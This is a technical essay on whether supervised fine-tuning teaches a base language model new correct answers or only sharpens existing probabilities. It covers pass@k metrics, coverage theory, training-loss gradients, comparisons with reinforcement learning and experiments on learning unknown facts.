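# Does supervised fine-tuning teach a base language model new correct answers, or only sharpen the probabilities it already has?

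## What the question means and how an answer could be measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not consistently answer questions. Developers then train it further. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect questions with example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. A fine-tuned model usually answers more questions correctly than its base model.

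The base model may already have been giving those extra right answers some of the time, say three times in ten, so that SFT only had to make them more frequent. Or it may have given them almost never, so that SFT added answers that were, for practical purposes, missing. If SFT mostly makes existing answers more frequent, a few training examples might be enough, and so might sampling the base model many times and keeping an answer that passes a check. If SFT supplies missing answers, the content of the examples matters a great deal.

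### How a model assigns probabilities

At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. A program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, which is why the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the notation of *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

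$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and a hundred give about 0.00003. Any one wording of a long solution is therefore very improbable, even from a model that solves the problem every time. The more useful measure is the total probability of all correct answers to a question. Researchers estimate it by sampling many answers from the base model and calculating the share that are correct, called the base success rate for that question.

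SFT trains the model directly on example answers, adjusting its parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes as $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over all pairs of question and example answer. The loss for one pair is zero when the model assigns the example answer a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

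### The claim that started the debate

The current debate goes back to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*, where they also fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. "Alignment" here means the training that turns a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that, if this is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

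A small set of examples could be enough for fine-tuning and still lead the model to give answers it had never given before, so the success of a small set does not show that the model learned nothing new. The main evidence from Zhou and colleagues also came from comparing which responses people preferred. Preferences depend on tone and layout as well as correctness, and the study did not count how often the base model already had the right answer.

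Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis came without precise definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Supporters have cited evidence that a model needs few examples, that few of its parameters have to change, and that prompts can make a base model follow instructions without fine-tuning. Critics have taken the hypothesis to predict that performance levels off after very little fine-tuning, and have found many tasks where it levels off only after a lot. None of this evidence shows how probable the right answers were before fine-tuning, which a direct test has to measure first.

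### Sharpening and new correct answers

Sharpening means moving probability towards answers that the base model already gives fairly often. It helps only where those answers are correct. Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers Sydney 60% of the time, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 5%. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which is a crude way to sharpen, gives Sydney 74% and Canberra 25%. The model becomes more consistent but is right less often. Fine-tuning on examples that name Canberra is also sharpening, since the base model already gave that answer often, but it moves probability towards the correct answer.

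A correct answer counts as new if the base model gave it rarely or never within a stated number of samples and it becomes clearly more probable after training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that the softmax gives every token, and so every finite answer, some probability. No answer is therefore new in the strict sense, which is why the definition needs a stated number of samples. Many sampling programs discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which does produce probabilities of exactly zero, but changing the settings can remove those zeros. Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible only if the total probability of a correct answer exceeds some small threshold under stated sampling settings.

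Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, suggest that a question is outside the model's reach if its success rate is below a threshold between 0.01 and 0.001. In practice, they draw 256 answers per question and treat the question as out of reach if none is correct. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of 256 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{256}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.012. Zero correct answers therefore puts the success rate below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. The rate could still be above zero, because a question with a true rate of 0.001 would produce 256 failures in a row 77% of the time.

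With a single threshold, even a small rise in success rate counts as a new ability if it crosses the threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. It classes a question as out of reach if the success rate is below 0.023, roughly the upper bound that zero successes in 128 samples would give, and as solvable if the rate is at least 0.125, or one expected success in eight tries. Questions in between are classed as transitional.

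Wang and colleagues also show that the same training can look like sharpening on single steps and like something new on whole problems. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.3. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training raises each step to 0.7, that becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, so the model goes from almost never solving the problem to solving it about one time in six. Under the definition above, the complete answer is new, even though each step was already fairly common. Wang and colleagues tested this in artificial algebra systems by training models only on single operations and then giving them problems with two to five. Success on these longer problems tracked the product of the step probabilities, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They used reinforcement learning,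 but the arithmetic does not depend on the training method.

### Counting successes over many samples

Most of the measuring tools come from research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model answers each question several times, a checker scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The model is not given example answers. Kim and colleagues explain that in GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, a question has no influence on an update if every sampled answer to it is wrong. The SFT loss, by contrast, raises the probability of an example answer even if the model would never have sampled it, so a limit on RLVR does not necessarily apply to SFT.

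The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over questions. If question $i$ has success rate $p_i$ and there are $N$ questions,

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Kim and colleagues use "accuracy" for the plain average of the $p_i$, which is pass@1. "Capability" is their word for whether correct answers exist at all among those a model can realistically produce, and they measure it by pass@k, usually with $k = 256$. For a single question the two always move together, but over a set of questions they can move apart, as their three-question example shows:

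| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, question 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Success rate, question 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Success rate, question 3 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| pass@256 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Model 1 is more accurate, but even with 256 tries it misses the third question almost half the time. If Model 2 were a base model and Model 1 its fine-tuned version, fine-tuning would raise the score with one try per question but lower it with 256. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern with RLVR, where the trained models scored higher than their base models at small $k$ but lower at large $k$.

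In practice nobody knows the $p_i$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual estimator. They draw $n$ samples per question, with $n$ at least as large as $k$ (200 in their case), count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Substituting the observed success rate into the earlier formula would give a biased result. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) interprets pass@k as the probability that the first success arrives within $k$ tries, so a curve of pass@k against $k$ shows how many tries a correct answer is likely to take.

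An average score also doesn't show which questions a model solves. Wu and colleagues found that, in one comparison, a base model and its RLVR-trained version each solved 12 questions on a reasoning test, but only 10 of those questions were the same. They therefore sort questions into four groups: those solved at least once by both models, by only the trained model, by only the base model, or by neither. One of their measures is the share of the trained model's solved questions that the base model never solved. This measure doesn't reflect how reliably the trained model solves each question, so a question that goes from 0 to 1 correct answer in 256 attempts counts as much as one that goes from 0 to 200.

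### Guesses, settings and faulty reasoning

For any success rate above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as $k$ grows, so even guessing can score highly when a benchmark has few possible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested an already instruction-tuned starting model on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per question, the model reached a pass@k of 1. Guessing at random among the 30 values would find the right one within 128 tries almost 99% of the time.

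Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ as a remedy. It is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its samples. On a harder version of the same problems, the starting model looked strong for τ below 0.01, but its score fell steeply at 0.025. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and that the weight concentrates near τ = 0 as $k$ grows. At very large $k$, pass@k therefore mostly counts the questions with a success rate above zero.

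Multiple-choice tests are even worse, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves them out of its pass@k comparisons. Single-try accuracy has a simple correction for guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) assumes that a model has the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. If the chance rate is $c$, accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, so $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$. A score of 55% on four-option questions would mean the model has the answer to 40% of them. The assumption is rough, since a model that can rule out one option guesses better than chance.

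Opinions differ on how large $k$ should be. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 2 to 32, because at larger values flawed reasoning can reach correct answers by chance, which blurs the differences between models. Yue and colleagues go up to 1,024 and argue that this is still a realistic number of samples, far fewer than it would take to find correct answers by generating random strings of tokens. The smaller range seems sensible for ranking models, but it is too small for deciding whether an answer was already in the base model, because 32 failures in a row only put the success rate below about 9%. It seems better to keep $k$ large and choose tasks where guessing is unlikely to work, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests.

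Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which divides the model's scores before the softmax. Raising it spreads probability more evenly across tokens, while lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely ones, which is itself a kind of sharpening without training. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their models the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour one model for reasons unrelated to what training added. Yue and colleagues sampled the base and trained models at 0.6, then raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model improved slightly at large $k$ but stayed behind the base model.

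The last difficulty is that automatic checks usually cover only the final answer, which can be correct even when the steps leading to it are wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a sample as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR-trained version. On two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up under ordinary pass@k but stayed clearly behind under the stricter count at every $k$ up to 1,024. On two easier sets the gap was less apparent, and on Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

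Yue and colleagues had earlier checked solutions by hand, with results more favourable to base models. Among questions that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 in the school-maths set GSM8K and 5 of 6 in AIME 2024. This is in some tension with the stricter count by Wen and colleagues, which at $k = 1{,}024$ also requires only one sound solution. The hand check is more trustworthy per question but covers very few hard ones. The larger study by Wen and colleagues relies on a model as judge, although they ran it several times per solution and verified some of the hardest cases themselves. A base model's rare right answers on hard maths are probably a mixture of real solutions and accidents, and counting final answers cannot separate them.

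### Trained facts and held-out questions

The test questions matter as much as the metric. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the birthplace of an obscure person, which nobody could deduce. If the base model almost never gave the right town and the fine-tuned model does, SFT has taught it a new correct answer, in the modest sense that the model has stored what the data contained. The right test for this kind of learning uses the same questions the model was trained on.

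Now suppose the test asks about other people, whose birthplaces appear nowhere in the fine-tuning data. Any improvement on these held-out questions must come from facts that the model learned in pretraining and now reports more reliably, unless it has become better at guessing.

Mathematics and programming are different, because a method learned on one problem can solve another. A gain on held-out problems shows that something generalised, which could be a method the examples taught or one the base model already used some of the time. Telling these apart requires the base model's success rate on the same problems. A gain on the training problems alone is weak evidence of generalisation, since the model may have memorised the solutions. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small maths model on its own correct answers, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training questions but only from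 62.6% to 63.4% on held-out questions.

### Working out a ratio

Comparing each question's success rate before and after training splits the total gain into sharpening and new correct answers. In an invented example, a test has 100 held-out questions. On 60 of them, the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and on the other 40 it rises from about 0 to 0.1. With one try per question, the 60 easier questions yield 48 correct answers on average instead of 30, and the 40 harder ones yield 4 instead of about 0. Sharpening therefore accounts for 18 of the 22 extra correct answers, or 82%, and the other 4 are new.

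That figure is for single tries. If "about 0" means a negligible rate, pass@256 on the same test rises from about 60% to about 100%, and all of that rise comes from the 40 harder questions. The same training can therefore look like mostly sharpening under pass@1 and entirely new answers under pass@256.

The split also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose that the base success rate on the harder questions was in fact 1%, and that it rises to 11%. The gain is still 22 answers. But a researcher who labels a question "new" when the base model shows no success in a fixed number of samples will get a different split for each number:

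| Base samples per question | Harder questions with no success, on average | Extra answers counted as new | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37 of 40 | 3.7 | 17% |
| 32 | 29 of 40 | 2.9 | 13% |
| 256 | 3 of 40 | 0.3 | 1% |

Under the two-threshold rule of Wang and colleagues, none of the 40 would count as newly solvable, because 11% is below 12.5%. The same training run can therefore yield any figure from zero to 17%, so a ratio means little without the threshold, the number of samples and the sampling settings.

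Selecting questions this way can also exaggerate the gain from training. The base model will fail some questions in the first batch only by bad luck, and its results on those will seem to improve in the next batch even if training did nothing. A second, independent batch from the base model shows how much of the apparent gain would occur without training.

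## What the mathematics of the training loss allows

The training loss determines how much each update raises the probability of a correct answer the model rarely gives, compared with one it often gives. For one question with a short list of possible answers, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect.

### One update on four answers

Suppose that every answer is a single token. Let $z_k$ be the score, or logit, of answer $k$ before the softmax, $p_k$ its probability, and $c$ the example answer. The cross-entropy loss is then

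$$-\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the loss is $p_c - 1$ for the logit of the example answer and $p_k$ for every other logit, a standard result that *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) also sets out. Gradient descent subtracts the derivative, multiplied by a step size. The example answer's logit therefore rises in proportion to $1-p_c$, and each other logit falls in proportion to its own probability. These changes are largest when the example answer has a low probability and shrink as that probability rises.

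*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly training pushes up the correct answer's logit, for any loss $f(p)$ that falls as the answer's probability $p$ rises. The push is $-f'(p)\,p(1-p)$, which equals $1-p$ for cross-entropy. For the loss $-p$ it equals $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$ and is close to zero for answers the model rarely gives.

The loss $-p$ can stand in for RLVR here. If $c$ is the only correct answer, the expected reward is $p_c$, so maximising the reward is the same as minimising $-p_c$. The match is exact only in this toy case, because Li and colleagues apply $-p$ to each token, while RLVR rewards whole answers.

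Now take four answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, of which only the last is correct. One step of size 1 has these effects:

| Answer | Before | After a cross-entropy step | After a $-p$ step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.699 |
| Second (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.264 | 0.201 |
| Third (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.133 | 0.090 |
| Fourth (correct) | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.0102 |

One step under cross-entropy more than quadruples the correct answer's probability, while a step under $-p$ barely changes it. The cross-entropy step also makes two of the wrong answers more likely, because the 0.70 answer loses so much probability that some of it goes to them. If the steps continue, the correct answer's probability passes one half after four steps under cross-entropy and after more than 70 under $-p$. If the 0.70 answer is correct, a single step raises its probability to about 0.79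 under cross-entropy and 0.76 under $-p$. The two losses are therefore nearly equivalent for sharpening but very different for answers the model almost never gives.

On rare answers, RLVR in practice can push harder than the loss $-p$, because GRPO divides the rewards in each group of samples by their standard deviation. With very large groups, this would raise the push from $p(1-p)$ to its square root, or from about 0.01 to 0.1 for the rare answer here. But with groups of eight, there is a 92% chance that no sample is correct, and then the question has no influence on the update.

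The same arithmetic applies to each token of a long answer. In a 100-token solution, for example, the base model might give 99 of the tokens a probability of 0.99 each and one crucial token 0.001. Under cross-entropy, the crucial token receives a push of 0.999, about as much as the other 99 combined. Under $-p$, it receives 0.001, against 0.98 for the others combined. So SFT with cross-entropy can in principle quite quickly make a solution common when one unlikely step has kept it rare, provided that the training data includes that solution.

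Cross-entropy raises the probability of a rare answer just as strongly when the answer is wrong, which is probably why a loss that raises rare answers less can sometimes work better. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that at the first instant of training $-p$ reduces the error faster than cross-entropy if the base model is strong, and more slowly if it is weak. "Strong" means that, at least 70% of the time, the true token and the token in the training example together hold at least 0.55 of the probability. "Weak" means that the model guesses evenly over the whole vocabulary. In the toy calculation, cross-entropy is never slower when the example is the right answer, so any advantage for $-p$ must come from examples that differ from the answer counted as correct. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of training, so the experiments with $-p$, described later, are better evidence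 about full runs.

### From one question to another

In the toy example, each question has its own logits, so training on one question cannot affect any other. In a real network, all questions share parameters, so SFT can improve or worsen the model's answers to held-out questions.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this influence into three factors. Suppose the model takes one small step of size $\eta$ on training question $x_u$ with example answer $y_u$. To first order, the log-probabilities of all answers to another question $x_o$ change by

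$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u).$$

$G$ is the same vector of derivatives as before, the difference between the model's current probabilities on the training question and the example answer. $K$ measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits on one question also moves the logits on the other. It is the product of the gradients of the two sets of logits. $A$ depends only on the current probabilities for $x_o$ and keeps them adding up to one.

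A new correct answer on a held-out question therefore requires both a strong push and a $K$ that carries the push to the right answer there. Suppose $K$ passes on a tenth of each logit change, and the held-out question starts with the same four probabilities. One cross-entropy step on the training question then raises the probability of the held-out question's fourth answer from 0.010 to about 0.012 and lowers that of its first from 0.70 to 0.69. The step helps if the fourth answer is also correct there, but hurts if the first is. In this simple case the answer itself carries over, and nothing in the loss makes the network carry over a method instead. Whether a method carries over depends on what pretraining has built into $K$, which the formula takes as given.

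Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, and they check this experimentally. They then fine-tuned models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples at a time and tracked the probabilities of different kinds of response to 500 of the training questions. The probability of the example answers rose steadily. The probability of rephrased versions rose slightly at first and then fell, while that of random strings of words fell throughout. The probability of answers to other training questions kept rising. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with material from another.

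The drop in the probability of rephrasings suggests that the training loss can overstate progress. If SFT makes one wording of a correct solution more likely and other wordings less likely, the total probability of a correct answer can rise much less than the probability of the training example. The study did not score answers for correctness, so it can't show how often this happens.

Their best-known finding, the "squeezing effect", is about a different kind of training, which uses negative gradients to lower the probability of a given response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, is one example. In the four-answer example, a step of size 1 that pushes down the 0.01 answer raises the favourite from 0.70 to 0.80, and lowers the second and third answers from 0.20 and 0.09 to 0.14 and 0.06. Pushing down an answer that was already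 unlikely therefore makes the model more certain of its favourite, whether or not the favourite is correct. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise attributes the effect to badly applied gradient ascent. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) adds that the finding describes a single update, and that the effect may not persist when training also contains positive examples.

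Plain SFT does not push down the probability of chosen responses in this way. Other answers lose probability because all the probabilities must sum to one, and SFT lowers the logit of the most probable wrong answer the most. If long SFT makes correct answers harder to find, as some later experiments report, the squeezing effect does not explain why.

### Coverage and the training loss

The mathematics so far follows single updates. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask what a model that has finished training on many examples can reach by repeated sampling. They compare the model $\hat\pi$ with a reference distribution $\pi$ over answers, which could be the source of the training data or an ideal solver, and define the coverage profile as

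$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The profile measures what the model misses, despite its name, so lower is better. For example, if the reference gives an answer probability 0.5 and the model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 500, so the answer counts as missed at $N = 256$ but not at $N = 1{,}000$.

They link this to best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A good profile is sufficient for this method to come close to the reference's success rate. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, drawing at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ answers gives a success rate at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ below the reference's. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that takes about 920 samples, and if $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.05, the shortfall is at most 6 percentage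 points.

Coverage is also necessary, but only in a worst-case sense. For any model, reference and $N$, there is some task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. On a particular task, a model could miss most of the reference's solutions and still do well with correct solutions of its own. The definition of coverage also treats two wordings of the same solution as different answers. The paper notes that a looser, answer-level version is enough for tasks where only the final answer matters.

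Training, however, minimises cross-entropy rather than the coverage profile. Cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$ over the reference's answers. The coverage profile measures how often that same log ratio exceeds $\log N$. The average and the tail of the log ratio can behave very differently, in two ways.

The loss can be very high even when coverage is fine. Suppose an answer is so rare that it never appears in the training data, and the fitted model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, although the model misses only that one rare answer. Longer outputs cause a milder version of the problem. In a graph-search task, Chen, Huang and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the required path, while coverage ended up about the same at every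 length.

Second, the loss can improve while coverage gets worse, which matters more for SFT. A small transformer was fine-tuned on a 90 to 10 mix of two classes of graph that required opposite rules for choosing a path. The model couldn't tell the classes apart. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best around the middle and then got worse, because the model increasingly favoured the rule for the common class.

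A simplified version shows why. A model that picks each rule half the time has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Picking them 90% and 10% of the time lowers it to 0.33, the lowest possible for a model that cannot distinguish the classes. But with eight samples per graph, the 50/50 model finds the correct path for 99.6% of graphs, while the 90/10 model finds it for only 95.7%.

Their main theorem is more encouraging, because it applies to new questions from the same distribution as the training data. It bounds the coverage profile of the model that fits the training examples best by

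$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{\log N} + C_{\text{coarse}}(N).$$

Both terms shrink as the number of examples grows. $C_{\text{fine}}$ reflects how many models the training could choose between at high precision. $C_{\text{coarse}}$ distinguishes only models whose probabilities differ by a large factor, which grows with $N$. Neither term depends explicitly on answer length. Enough good examples can therefore teach a model to reach good answers to held-out questions, even when its loss still looks poor.

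The theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that some setting of the model reproduces the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit to the examples. Without the first, there is a case with two candidate models in which the one that fits best has the worse coverage at least a quarter of the time, however many examples there are. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent in a simple linear model, coverage again depends on length, though rescaling the gradients removes this dependence. The theorem does not establish how many examples a large language model would need in practice. Coverage is also relative to the source of the examples, so training on poor examples leads to good coverage of poor answers.

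### How far the base model is from always being right

Consider now the most that sharpening could achieve with a perfect checker. Take the base model's distribution $\pi_0$ for one question, delete every wrong answer, and rescale the rest to add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is the base model's total probability of being correct, which is what the base success rate estimates. This ideal reweighting adds no answers and leaves the relative odds of the correct ones unchanged. For every answer that survives, $\pi^*/\pi_0 = 1/Z$, so the divergence from the base model is simply

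$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi^*(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z.$$

No other distribution that is always correct lies closer to the base model by this measure. The distance is 2 bits when $Z = 0.25$ and about 10 bits when $Z = 0.001$. Sampling until the checker accepts an answer produces exactly this distribution, and takes 4 draws on average in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Power sampling, covered in a later section, instead reweights answers by their own probability. It needs no checker, so it can just as well favour wrong answers.

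The formula shows no natural boundary between sharpening and new correct answers, because each halving of the base success rate adds one bit, whatever the starting rate. It also connects to the coverage profile, since with $\pi^*$ as the reference, $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of questions whose base success rate is at most $1/N$.

The questions a model rarely answers correctly contribute most of the total distance on a test. If 60 questions have $Z = 0.5$ and 40 have $Z = 0.001$, the 40 hard ones account for about 87% of the bits. One general method could solve all the hard questions, so training doesn't have to store 10 bits for each.

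In practice, SFT usually trains the model toward the particular solutions in its dataset rather than toward $\pi^*$. The loss on those solutions depends partly on their wording, so it can be high even when $Z$ is 1. A high initial loss is therefore poor evidence that the examples contain something the base model cannot do.

### What the examples leave out

The SFT loss raises the probability of whatever the examples contain, so it may not raise the probability of behaviour they never show. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove this for a model that searches for a path through a branching graph. SFT on shortest paths never shows the model a dead end, so the model does not learn to backtrack efficiently. RLVR starts from the model's own searches, which include dead ends, and with a penalty for long paths the model does learn to backtrack efficiently.

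After training, the expected time to reach a target is proportional to $WK$ for RLVR and $WL^K$ for SFT. For three branches, three stages and five edges, these are 9 and 375, ignoring constants. But Wei and Kim also proved that SFT achieves $WK$ when trained on paths generated by the RLVR model, so the longer time for SFT depends on the original training examples. It also depends on giving every position in the graph its own parameters, which rules out transfer from positions in the examples to those outside them. A real network might transfer some of what it learned.

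Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, make a similar case with language models. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on maths and general reasoning. RLVR raised the average general-reasoning score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem roughly matched RLVR on maths but did worse on general reasoning. But RLVR had trained on eight sampled solutions per problem. SFT on as many correct solutions as RLVR had produced, about 39,000, came close to RLVR, and adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers brought it level. With that larger dataset, SFT on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RLVR-trained model and 10% from a stronger model did better than RLVR.

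They attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, and support this with a theorem about a one-layer transformer. In their model, each question contains $K$ cues, each pointing to a different correct answer. Most of the SFT data use one "head" answer, and the other answers are rare. SFT and RLVR both do well on ordinary questions. On altered questions that contain only one kind of cue, RLVR almost always succeeds. SFT also succeeds if the matching answer makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers for that question, but it is right at most half the time if the share is $1/K$ or less.

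This result may not be much evidence about new correct answers. The output layer stores every link between cue and answer before fine-tuning begins and never changes. Training only adjusts how much attention goes to each cue, starting from equal attention to all of them. With 10 questions, 100 cues per question and links just strong enough to allow the error rate in the theorem, the paper's formula gives an accuracy of about 99% at that starting point, on both ordinary and altered questions. The base model therefore has little left to learn, and an accuracy of at most one half after SFT on narrow data means it has lost an ability it already had.

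The comparison also favours RLVR because RLVR uses the exact gradient of the expected reward, so it never has to update from a group of samples that are all wrong. Both methods take only a single, very large step.

The condition for SFT to succeed is also restrictive. Shares of the training data must add up to one, so at most $\log K$ methods can each reach the required share of $1/\log K$. With 100 methods per question, at most four can. The theorem does not show that SFT can match RLVR on all methods at once. A larger dataset from the same source supplies more examples of a rare method but does not raise its expected share. The experiments with more solutions per problem are therefore stronger evidence for the value of scale than the theorem is.

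## Experiments on facts the model does and does not already know

Researchers can separate the two effects of SFT more cleanly with obscure facts, such as the birthplaces in the earlier example, than with reasoning problems. They test the base model on the facts before fine-tuning and keep some of the facts out of the training data.

### Sorting facts by repeated questioning

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, set the pattern for these experiments. They put questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. Each prompt began with four solved questions of the same kind, to show the model the expected format. The choice of solved questions affects the answer, so they used ten different sets. For each set they recorded one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step,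 and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. The results place each fact in one of four categories:

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct |

About a quarter of the facts were HighlyKnown and about a third were Unknown.

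Zero correct answers in 160 samples puts the success rate below about 1.9% with 95% confidence, but only at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities before rescaling them. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, that would lower Melbourne from 5% to about 0.5%, leaving a 44% chance that none of the 160 samples would contain it. Some Unknown answers may therefore have had a probability of several per cent under ordinary sampling.

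A model can also store a fact that it fails to give when asked directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a model that can complete a Wikipedia sentence about the first concert by the band Oasis but cannot answer a plain question about it. "Unknown" therefore means that the base model rarely or never gives the answer to a direct question. That fits the definition of a new correct answer used so far, but the network may still contain some trace of the fact. The category does predict behaviour well, since the model got at most 3.2% of held-out Unknown questions right after fine-tuning, whatever data Gekhman and colleagues used.

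### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning datasets of equal size, about 6,100 examples each, and varied the share of Unknown facts from 0% to 100%. They trained the model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on facts whose subjects and answers did not appear in the training set.

By the end of training, the model answered every training question correctly, including the Unknown ones, so SFT can teach facts that the base model never gave in 170 attempts. But the model learned the Unknown examples more slowly than the Known ones (the other three categories together). When held-out accuracy peaked, usually after five to ten epochs, the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones.

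The model can learn Unknown facts later even though cross-entropy pushes hardest on rare answers, because those answers start with much lower probabilities. Known facts probably also benefit from one another's examples, since every example teaches the model to give a short, direct answer, while the content of an Unknown fact has to come from its own example.

After the peak, held-out accuracy fell as the model learned more Unknown facts. A linear regression over all the datasets gave

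$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples of each type that the model has learned. For a dataset that is half Unknown, the formula predicts that learning the Unknown half costs about 4 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% at the end. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to the peak but prevented most of the later decline. The damage even spread to types of question absent from the training data, where accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 for the trained types.

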